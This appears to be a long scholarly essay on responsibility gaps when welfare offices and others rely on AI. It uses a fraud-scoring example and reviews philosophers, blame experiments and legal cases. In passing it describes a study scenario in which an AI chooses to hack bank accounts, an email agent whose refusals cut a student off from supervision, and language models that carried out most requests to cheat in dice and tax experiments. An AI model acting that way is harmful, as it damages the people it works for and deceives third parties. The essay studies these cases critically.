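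The error rates may also change. Grant and colleagues mention a program for screening CVs that favoured applicants called Jared, presumably because the company that supplied the data once had a star employee of that name. Such a rule fits the old records but is useless for choosing new staff. Durán discusses a neural network that supposedly recognised criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. He objects that this figure came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, and that the network included no concept or theory of what makes someone a criminal. A high test score therefore isn't enough for a reliabilist either.

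Humphreys argued that a single error can be serious enough to undermine trust in a system, even if such errors are extremely rare. Durán replies that whether it should do so depends on the cause of the error. If a serious error was a random fault, people may continue to trust the system. If the error recurs when they repeat the run under similar conditions, it is probably systematic, and they have to find out what was wrong with their evidence of reliability. They may then be able to trust the system only under certain conditions, such as using face recognition only when nobody is wearing a mask. A fraud model that gives the same claim the same score every time will repeat nearly all its mistakes, so by this test the office should treat them as systematic.

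*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on Durán and Formanek's theory, argues that people responsible for a system can't assume its results are correct when errors could have serious moral or legal consequences. But checking can be expensive. Investigating flagged claims shows the office how many of its 670 flags were mistaken, but to find the frauds the model missed, it has to investigate people the model did not flag. A random sample of 500 such claims would contain about one of the 20 missed frauds on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none. The office would have to investigate thousands of people who had given it no cause for suspicion before it could say with much confidence that its model catches 90 per cent of fraud.

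The record may also cover some claimants much better than others. If nearly all the claims in the test came from employees with monthly wages, the office has little evidence about how often the model is wrong about self-employed people like the decorator, so it can't even say that the model is usually right in cases like his.

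## What missing knowledge does to responsibility

The office in the benefits case never found out how often its model is wrong about self-employed people like the decorator. If the model flagged him by mistake and his rent is now three weeks late, he may feel that somebody owes him more than an apology. But the developer, the manager and the caseworker can all truthfully say they didn't know the model would make that mistake.

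Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when machines learn, ignorance can be a good excuse for everyone involved at once. Much of the later debate is a reply to him.

### The argument for a gap

People usually divide responsibility for a device between its maker and its user according to how they expect the device to behave. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could have expected that. Matthias thinks learning machines disrupt this division, since nobody can write a reliable manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it works.

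One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its settings since it went into service. The manufacturer also could not have ruled out such mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error. The building's operators can't step in either, because nobody could supervise 16 lifts on 90 floors in real time.

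The argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The people who operate it can't either.
4. Nobody else is responsible instead, and neither is the machine.

It follows that nobody is responsible when the machine causes harm in such a case. Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up these machines, so he expects the gap to widen.

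His conclusion is narrower than it sounds. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for *selling* the lifts if it failed to advertise their dangers properly, but he calls this "a different point". He also doesn't think someone must be responsible for every accident. In his view, if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

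The argument works best for machines that keep learning in use. The fraud model stays the same between retrainings, so its developer can test exactly what the office will run. She can predict roughly how many honest claimants it will flag, but not which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. That may be right about one executive and one lift. But a manager whose model flags 490 honest people in every 10,000 claims can hardly say she didn't know that some honest people would be flagged.

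Matthias's medical example has the same weakness. A program looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which leads to more false alarms. He concludes that they aren't responsible for a false alarm, because they moved the errors to where they do less damage. This may be a good defence, but it doesn't rest on ignorance, since the programmers knew there would be false alarms and think they were worth it. A manager who defends her cut-off has to make the same kind of case, and the decorator can disagree with it.

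### Tracing harm to an earlier choice

A driver who is too drunk to see a cyclist lacks both knowledge and control when he hits her. People still blame him, because he had both when he started drinking with his car keys in his pocket. Philosophers call this *tracing*. It challenges how Matthias uses his first premise, because it denies that someone must have had knowledge and control at the time of the harm to be responsible for it. On this view, someone who deploys a system she can't predict may have to answer for that choice and for the sort of harm she could have expected from it.

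Whether a manager is excused because she couldn't predict a model's errors depends on why she couldn't predict them. Suppose the developer told her that he had hardly tested the model on self-employed people, and offered to test it on them within a month. She declined because she didn't want to delay the launch. Her ignorance was *culpable* because she knew how to find out and chose not to. It would be odd if skipping the test made her less blameworthy than a colleague who ran it, saw the bad results and launched the model anyway.

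In a different version, the manager ordered the test and the model did well. But a week before the decorator's claim, his bank changed the layout of its statements, and the model treated the new layout as a sign of forgery. The caseworker had never seen it either. She stopped the payment and asked the bank, which took three weeks to confirm that the statement was genuine. Tracing responsibility back leads to the decision to use a well-tested model. If that decision was reasonable, nobody seems to be to blame.

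Many real cases will be harder to judge than these two. Perhaps it never occurred to the manager that self-employed people might need a separate test. Then we have to ask whether it should have occurred to her and, if nobody taught her to think about such things, whether her superiors should have known that she needed training. This search can go back a long way without reaching anyone who knowingly did wrong. An office can shorten it by writing down what a manager has to find out before she switches on a model, so that she can't later say she never thought of it.

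Wood and Rebera propose a strict duty of this kind. They think that by default people should not deploy an opaque system, and that anyone who lacks a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make should not deploy it at all. Someone who understands it a little may use it within limits that reflect how little she knows. A welfare office could run its model only on employees with monthly wages until it had tested the model on other people. The decorator's claim would then have gone to a caseworker without a score, which would have prevented the mistake that followed the skipped test, though not the one about the bank statement.

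They are less convincing about when the need for an opaque system is great enough to justify using one. They treat judgment as a resource that people use up and have to replenish. In their main example, a military commander should hand tasks to such a system only if she would otherwise become too exhausted to make the remaining decisions well. If she still has plenty of judgment left at the end of the day, she delegated too much. This seems to leave her little in reserve for an emergency. The standard also suits an army better than a welfare office. A commander under attack can't recruit more officers that afternoon, whereas a ministry has years to hire caseworkers. If overwork justifies using an opaque model, a ministry can create that justification by cutting staff.

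Wood and Rebera also hold that a machine can take over the tasks in someone's job but never the responsibility. In their view, people can redistribute responsibility but not eliminate it. If responsibility means blame, the bank statement is a counterexample, because nobody involved did anything wrong.

### Denying the gap

Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict unwarranted harm, and so rejects the premise that the people in charge lack control. He also wants to support the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The manager of a welfare office is in a similar position. She can't choose whom the model flags, but she can raise the cut-off, order a test or switch the model off.

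This is a good answer to the claim that the software was outside the office's control. But the decorator had the same control over the model in both versions of her story, and it would be unfair to judge her equally harshly in both. The versions differ in what she could have known, so an argument about control can answer only part of Matthias's case.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for a harm to a human being, we can hold that person responsible, and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is. In that case it was a mistake to demand a culprit, and there is still no gap.

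Tigard accepts that there may be nobody to blame but rejects calling such a case a gap. After the trouble with the bank statement, Tigard could tell the decorator that his anger is understandable but has no proper target, as if a storm had delayed his money. But the comparison is imperfect, because the office chose to run the model and benefits from it. Even if nobody is to blame, the decorator can reasonably ask the office to pay the late fee on his rent.

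In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs allows that autonomous systems may create such gaps but denies that these have to be a problem. He disputes none of Matthias's premises, only his warning that the gap threatens morality and the law. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have made a similar case by comparing AI with bridges. People accept that a bridge occasionally collapses even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think people can accept learning systems too, provided that the systems reduce the overall risk and keep the risk to each person as low as technically feasible.

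Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But they object that the comparison assumes too much, because it is still unclear whether people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. A manager deciding how many self-employed claimants to include in a test may find no accepted answer. Until there is one, it will often be hard to tell whether a mistake was careless.

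### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has relied on too vague an idea of responsibility, and they distinguish four kinds that can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | The model misreads a new kind of bank statement |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to one another | The caseworker can't tell a colleague why this file reached her |
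| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its conduct to a forum with the power to question it | The developer won't let the office show Parliament how the model works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The manager thinks testing is the developer's job, and the developer thinks it is hers |

These gaps have different causes, so a measure that closes one may do nothing for another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of their welfare systems in some American states. If a contractor is keeping secrets, a simpler model won't help. A contract that requires disclosure will, but it would still leave nobody to blame for the misread bank statement.

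All four gaps can arise without a machine that learns. When an office replaces its caseworkers' discretion with rules written into a program, the programmers who translate the law into software take over some of that discretion, and the public seldom sees their work. A claimant can find it just as hard to get an explanation from such an office as from one that uses a neural network.

The gap in active responsibility is the most useful addition because it can exist before anything goes wrong. Matthias asks whom people can blame after the lift has made its mistake, while looking for missing active responsibility means asking who should be testing the lift now. In the decorator's case, a manager who saw wrongly stopped payments as her concern would probably have accepted the developer's offer. The gap in culpability can make this problem worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who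 can regularly avoid blame have less reason to take care, and that a frustrated public may look for a scapegoat. The caseworker is an obvious candidate because her name is on the confirmation.

### Gaps that people might welcome

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and thinks some of these gaps are good. His argument starts from choices like those some doctors faced early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose a doctor can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. She may count the years of healthy life she can expect to save and choose the younger patient. Even if that is the best choice, she has failed someone she had a duty to help, and she may feel this for years. Danaher calls such choices *tragic* because they leave a moral stain whatever the person does.

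He describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, hand the choice to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. If the doctor hands the choice to a colleague, the colleague has to live with it instead. A machine has no conscience, so delegating to it may cause less distress. But people benefit only if they don't then insist on finding a human to take responsibility.

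Danaher says this is true only sometimes, and that the design of some machines makes the burden of tragic choices heavier. It also doesn't apply to most of what a welfare office does. With enough time and evidence, the office can find out whether the decorator cheated. A better example is an emergency fund with money for one more grant when two families are about to lose their homes. A program that picked one of the families would spare the caseworker a painful choice.

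However, somebody has to tell the program how much weight to give to small children, illness or time on the waiting list, and that person then faces the tragic choice in a more general form. Only a lottery would avoid this, and a lottery doesn't require AI. The program also relieves the caseworker of a distressing decision, but it leaves the family without a grant with nobody to argue with. An official who never has to refuse anyone in person may be slower to ask for a larger fund.

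### What the affected person may ask

All these views concern the people who built or used the system. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also considers the person affected, whom he calls the responsibility patient. He accepts that people need control and knowledge to be responsible, and assumes that only humans can be. The usual argument for explainable AI is that its users should know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh adds that the people affected may demand reasons, and that those who use the system owe them an answer.

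"I didn't know" can be a sufficient excuse if responsibility means deserving blame, but if it means being *answerable*, a caseworker who says this may be admitting that she lacks the explanation she owes the decorator. An office that expects claimants to ask why it flagged them should therefore make sure it can answer before it starts using the model.

A right to ask for reasons doesn't settle whom to ask. Coeckelbergh discusses a March 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its software apparently classified her as a false alarm. He lists those who might be responsible: the software's developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state regulator. Her family could have asked most of these in turn and been told each time to ask someone else.

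Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, suggest a more definite answer for AI agents, starting with the *principal*, the person who gives the agent its task. An agent takes so many small steps that she can't approve each one without losing the benefit of using one, so they want much of the oversight to happen in advance. The principal writes an agenda stating what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it has to stop and ask. Later she inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

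In one example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence and declines requests that seem unimportant. Each refusal looks reasonable, but together they cut a student off from supervision. The leader notices a commitment to her students that she had never written down only when she reads the record. Similarly, a welfare office's agent might suspend every claim that lacks a monthly payslip, as its instructions permit, until a manager notices at the end of the month that nearly everyone it suspended is self-employed.

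Baum and colleagues distinguish two defences. The principal can *justify* what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or *excuse* it by admitting a fault that she couldn't reasonably have been expected to prevent. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. In every case she owes an answer first, even if she did everything her role required. They call this *strict moral answerability*.

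The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this strictness. He thinks people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the opportunity came earlier. The manager couldn't have foreseen the new bank statement, but she could have taken precautions against honest people losing their money by mistake, for instance by limiting how long a payment may stay on hold. The decorator can ask her what precautions she took, and she should have an answer.

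The company that supplied the agent may also owe him an answer, for example if it ignored a limit that the manager had written into the agenda. Baum and colleagues deny that more responsibility for one person means less for the others, so the manager and the company can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

This makes it harder for an office to send a claimant away with nothing, but Baum and colleagues don't settle who should pay compensation. They also set aside cases with several principals, though a public office usually has several because ministers, managers and caseworkers all give instructions. They admit that agendas and inspections can become empty formalities. They conclude that people shouldn't deploy a high-risk agent yet if nobody can make it properly overseeable, which is close to Wood and Rebera's default.

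People can also accept responsibility they don't owe. Nyholm and Lang, in an article on black-box AI in healthcare, argue that responsibility gaps are real and that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they aren't strictly to blame for. The manager could ring the decorator after the trouble with the bank statement, apologise and pay his late fee. He would probably appreciate this, but it depends on her goodwill, and a claimant with a less generous manager would get nothing.

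### Where the verdicts part

Few of these writers discuss welfare offices, so the verdicts in the table are extrapolations from their arguments.

| View | The manager skipped the test | The bank changed its statements |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | She may answer for launching the model, but nobody answers for this stopped payment | Nobody is responsible |
| Tracing | She is to blame | Nobody is to blame |
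| Himmelreich | She had enough control to be responsible | She had the same control, but may have an excuse |
| Tigard | She is responsible, so there is no gap | Nobody is a fitting target, so there is no gap |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | She failed in her active responsibility and is culpable | There is a gap in culpability, but the office can still explain itself |
| Danaher | The choice wasn't tragic, so there is no reason to welcome a gap | The same |
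| Coeckelbergh | The office owes the decorator reasons | The same |
| Baum and colleagues | She owes an answer and has no good one, so she is open to blame | She owes an answer but not an admission of guilt |

On most of these views, the manager is responsible if she skipped the test, and even Matthias's footnote leaves room for criticising the launch. The views differ more about the bank statement. On hardly any of them is she to blame for it, but they differ on whether the decorator can still demand something, such as an explanation. It therefore matters a great deal which of the two stories is true. The decorator cannot tell from the letter he received, and the only evidence may be an old email in which the developer offered to run a test.

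### Not knowing who decided

Suppose he complains, and the office finds that his payment stopped on the 14th. Its log doesn't show whether a caseworker confirmed the flag or the software suspended the payment by itself. Coeckelbergh points out that responsibility is hard to attribute when nobody can trace what happened from the records. But this is a problem of evidence. If a caseworker stopped the payment out of spite, she is to blame even if nobody ever finds out. And if a manager had the logs deleted after a week to save storage, she may have to answer for that, whoever stopped the payment.

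It would be different if the decorator's renewal form had been lying in an unopened pile and the software paid only people whose forms somebody had processed. Something like this seems to have happened to the New Zealanders who lost their benefits while officials fell behind with the paperwork. In such a case, even perfect records would show that nobody had decided to stop the man's payment. Somebody may still be responsible for letting the pile grow, but there would be no point in looking for a person who decided his case.

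When officials can't establish who made a decision, it doesn't follow that nobody made it. Even if nobody did, somebody may still be responsible. Officials can easily miss both points. If the office tells the decorator that it can't establish who stopped his payment, he has learned only that its records are poor. Somebody may still have stopped it, and may even remember doing so.

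## What studies show about blame and human checking

Even when an office cannot establish who stopped a payment, people will still blame somebody. Psychologists have studied whom they blame, usually by describing a harm that involved both a person and a machine and asking participants to rate how much each is to blame.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants. All five used versions of one story, in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after talking to a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated on scales from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen what happened. Each party had its own scale, so participants could raise one party's rating without lowering another's.

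In the first study, with 50 participants, Brown only asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI works out for itself that hacking is the best way. On average, participants rated the AI's role in causing the losses at 80 and Brown's at 42. The second study varied how much of the plan came from Brown.

| Brown's part in the story | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
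| He tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| He asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| He mentions his political plans, and the AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The study's reported group sizes add up to 162, three more than the number of people recruited, but this discrepancy is too small to explain differences of 20 or 30 points.

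Carro and Lagnado treat the first row as a case in which both Brown and the AI intended the harm. People usually see whoever is closest to a harm as its main cause, which here would be the AI. Participants may have rated Brown higher because an AI that follows orders looks more like his instrument. The third study, with 160 participants, reversed the roles, so that a man hacked the bank on the AI's orders. Participants gave the man 83 for causing the losses and the AI 57, so the human got the higher rating whether he gave the order or carried it out.

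The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying results from a security test or never run the test. Participants rated the developer's role in causing the losses at about 80 in both versions. Their ratings of Brown fell, while those of the AI hardly changed.

### Why ratings can't settle who is responsible

Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people continue to hold humans causally responsible even when an AI chooses its own methods. But this doesn't rule out a gap, because people can blame someone who doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility. A survey might find that most of the decorator's neighbours blame the caseworker, but it wouldn't show whether she could have known that the flag was wrong.

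The developer in the story is also careless, like the manager who skipped a test. Matthias and his critics disagree mainly about cases like the well-tested model that misread a new kind of bank statement, which this story can't test.

Some of the ratings would also be strange if taken as settling who is responsible. In the last row of the table, Brown has only told an AI that he wants to raise money for a political campaign, yet participants gave him 49 out of 100 for blame. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had stated only his goal of raising money, his causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI. He did the same thing in both stories, and his responsibility can't depend on how many parts the AI is described as having.

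Surveys can still provide relevant evidence, because what a manager *should* have known depends partly on what precautions people can reasonably expect of her, and surveys can show what people do expect. They may also help predict how juries and newspapers will react, since both rely on common sense about causes. Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive rather than normative. Their study covers only one fictional crime, and they note that earlier research on whether people blame machines more than humans is mixed.

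### Hiding behind a machine

In 2017, Lufthansa's ticket prices rose sharply after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested 149 participants at a German university in 2019 to see whether people can hide behind algorithms.

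Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine someone else's bonus. The agent was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that Feier and colleagues had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units (€4), and stated in advance what they would do for each combination of choice and outcome.

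People were fairly generous even to choosers who failed. Those who failed by relying on their own answers got 8.53 extra units on average, and those who failed by relying on the algorithm got 12.96. Delegating to a human agent made almost no difference. Choosers got 7.29 units when they failed alone and 8.26 when they failed by relying on the agent. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

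This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The algorithm saved its users about 44 cents, with a p-value of 0.041, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. But Feier and colleagues made four comparisons of this kind, and a standard correction for that would require a p-value below 0.0125. Finding a significant effect for machines and no significant effect for humans also doesn't show that the two effects differ. Participants did not noticeably exploit the advantage. The share who delegated was 56 per cent with the algorithm and 46 per cent with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate. Feier and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and say that others need to replicate it.

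There is stronger evidence that some ways of delegating make people less honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. Several used a game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results for one cent per point. The rolls totalled 35 points, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

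When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

| How participants instructed the program | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data for training it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

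The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that this is easier if they never have to spell out the lie. With a dial, they can ask for more profit without typing a rule that a two becomes a six.

The 15 per cent figure may partly reflect how Köbis and colleagues scored the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have had about a 14 per cent chance of being scored as honest. However, the overall pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers that participants had the program report, and changing the dial's labels made little difference.

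If the manager in the benefits case asks the developer for a model that "maximises savings", her request works like that dial. The model may learn to flag honest people whose paperwork is unusual, without her having to write that the office should stop their payments. If she had to write that rule herself, she might notice what she was asking for.

In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human and for a language model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no reliable evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In another experiment, participants reported earnings that were taxed at 35 per cent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the participants' income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent,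 a small but statistically significant difference.

The language models carried out about 95 per cent of the requests for full cheating in the die game and about 60 per cent in the tax experiment. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent, although they lost money by refusing. The models tested, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiments do show that an organisation can lose somebody who might refuse when it replaces a person with software.

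### The moral crumple zone

Someone whose job depends on agreeing with a machine finds it harder to refuse, and she may also take the blame if she agrees and the machine was wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

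One of Elish's main examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle then became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. For a time, one pilot pushed his control forward while the other pulled his back, and the design gave neither any way to feel what the other was doing.

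The official French report described a combination of causes, including the design of the warnings and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

The pattern was similar after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no instrument that directly measured the reactor's water level, so the operators misjudged it from the level in a different tank. After the Uber crash in Arizona, the local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported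 that the car's built-in safety features, which probably would have stopped it in time, were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Elish accepts that these operators made mistakes, but she objects that the mistakes took up most of the attention when other people had created the conditions for them. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Patients' complaints of pain were the operators' only sign that it had malfunctioned. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer's software. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a sudden and widely reported accident.

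A few famous accidents can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. In the experiments on blame, Brown got less blame than the AI when the AI chose the hacking, and delegating to an algorithm made people slightly more lenient. These results may seem to contradict her, but neither Brown nor the people in the puzzle experiment were supposed to watch the machine and step in. Pilots and safety drivers have that job, and they are also the last people to touch the controls.

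A caseworker who confirms a flag is more like the man in Carro and Lagnado's reversed story, who does what the AI tells him. Participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. The two cases are too different to predict how people would judge her, because he knew he was robbing a bank, whereas she thinks she is protecting public money.

### One button or six

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants with one action could only confirm or reject the AI's choice, much like the caseworker.

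This group felt less morally responsible for a crash than the other three did. They also felt that they knew less and had a weaker causal connection to the outcome, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers may be able to remove dangerous options without making people feel less responsible, provided that a meaningful choice remains.

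That conclusion holds only if feelings of responsibility are a good guide to control, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt that they are. Faas and colleagues made every action in the tenth video lead to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. People with several actions felt more responsible afterwards, although none of their actions could have saved the drone in that video. Some of them had probably also crashed it earlier through their own mistakes, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an office could perhaps make its caseworkers feel responsible by giving them a second button that does very little. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

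Participants also contributed less to safety than hoped. Those given only one action made the best decisions, because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine videos. Cutting the choice from six actions to two did not measurably improve decisions. Participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, probably because doing nothing would not have helped the drone. A caseworker's rejection is more useful, since it can release the money. The participants were also not trained overseers, and no real drone or rent was at risk.

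### How often officials change the output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when there is evidence against it. Elish reviews research that gives some reasons to expect this bias. Pilots generally pay less attention as automation increases, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in planes that pilots mainly monitor. A person who rarely has to correct a system may therefore be badly prepared to do so.

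Officials may rarely overrule a system for reasons other than automation bias, so counting how often they do is not enough to measure that bias. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the software calculated each person's group from 24 pieces of information. The third group contained about 30 per cent of the unemployed, including many people with chronic illnesses or disabilities, and in practice the job centres offered them little help.

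Clerks could change the result, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, they mostly lacked the time to consider each case, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

Many of the clerks behind these figures probably accepted results they didn't believe in because disagreeing was slow and risky. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of the job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, which makes too much trust in the software a poor explanation. Training clerks to be more sceptical would have done little to make disagreeing quicker or safer.

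The figure may also underestimate the clerks' influence. During the interview, a clerk had to choose one of 22 set answers to match what the person described as their main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted to help could choose the answer that led to a better group, and the statistics would still show that she had accepted the software's result.

An override rate is hard to judge without the system's error rate. In the benefits case, 490 of the 670 flagged claims are honest. If caseworkers rejected 1 per cent of the flags, or about 7, then 483 honest people would lose their payments even if all 7 rejections were right, which would mean the checking was failing badly. This calculation would be harder in Poland, because there was no agreed right answer about which group a person belonged in.

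Showing caseworkers the reason for each flag might help them catch mistakes, especially if they can check the reason, as they can with a shared address. But a plausible reason might also make a mistaken flag more convincing. An office could test this by secretly adding old claims whose correct outcomes it knows to the caseworkers' files. Suppose that without reasons, caseworkers reject 30 out of 50 mistaken flags and 5 out of 50 correct ones. With reasons, they reject 20 mistaken flags and 2 correct ones. The reasons made them more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, and 10 more honest people would lose their money.

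### Whether confirming is deciding

A caseworker who confirms a flag has decided to let it stand, unless she clicked by accident. She has decided that this man's payment should stop only if she could have rejected the flag and her answer depended on what was in his file.

She can decide cases without often disagreeing with the model. If she reads the decorator's bank statements, believes they are forged and confirms the flag, she has decided his case, even if she is wrong and has agreed with the last 99 flags too. But if she would have confirmed the flag whatever the statements showed, she has applied the manager's rule that flagged payments stop, rather than deciding the case herself.

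By this test, different people can be making the decision in different offices, even when the software is the same. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many parts of Poland the computer was the "ultimate decision-maker", while elsewhere clerks used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. A clerk who weighed the profile against everything else she knew about someone made the decision herself. When a clerk had no time to do that, the result came mostly from choices that other people had built into the scoring.

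Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, investigated who made those choices. The labour ministry had no direct authority over how local job centres distributed help, but it could influence them through legislation and by developing their software. The algorithm differed from the law it was supposed to implement, and the study found that these differences came largely from the ministry and the employment service rather than from programmers. A clerk who accepted a profile without thinking was therefore often carrying out a policy that officials had made out of public view.

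Treating a person who signs something as having decided it, whether or not she read it, is often a good rule for organisations because it gives people a reason to read what they sign. But the rule makes her answerable for the result even if she never considered it.

Planted files can show how well a group of caseworkers checks its flags, but to know what one of them did on a particular afternoon, the office needs a record of what she looked at. If the log shows that she had the decorator's file open for eleven seconds and never opened his bank statements, it is hard to believe she decided anything about them.

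## How law settles who made a decision

If the decorator sues, a judge has to rule on his case even if nobody can say how the model scored him or what the caseworker was thinking during her eleven seconds. Courts in several countries have had to attribute decisions despite such gaps, and they have looked at quite different facts to do so. None of the leading cases concerns a fraud model, so applying them to the decorator's case is partly guesswork.

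### A letter without a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and an official, Ian Celantano, discussed the request with both of them by phone. Pintarich asked him to put the terms in writing for the bank. Celantano typed some details into a template, and software produced and sent a letter that he never read. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included interest. The bank lent Pintarich the money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The office later demanded the interest anyway, but eventually cancelled part of it.

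In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges read the letter as Pintarich did but still ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much, and he had not reached a conclusion. Despite the letter, then, nobody had made a decision. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but they thought such cases would be rare.

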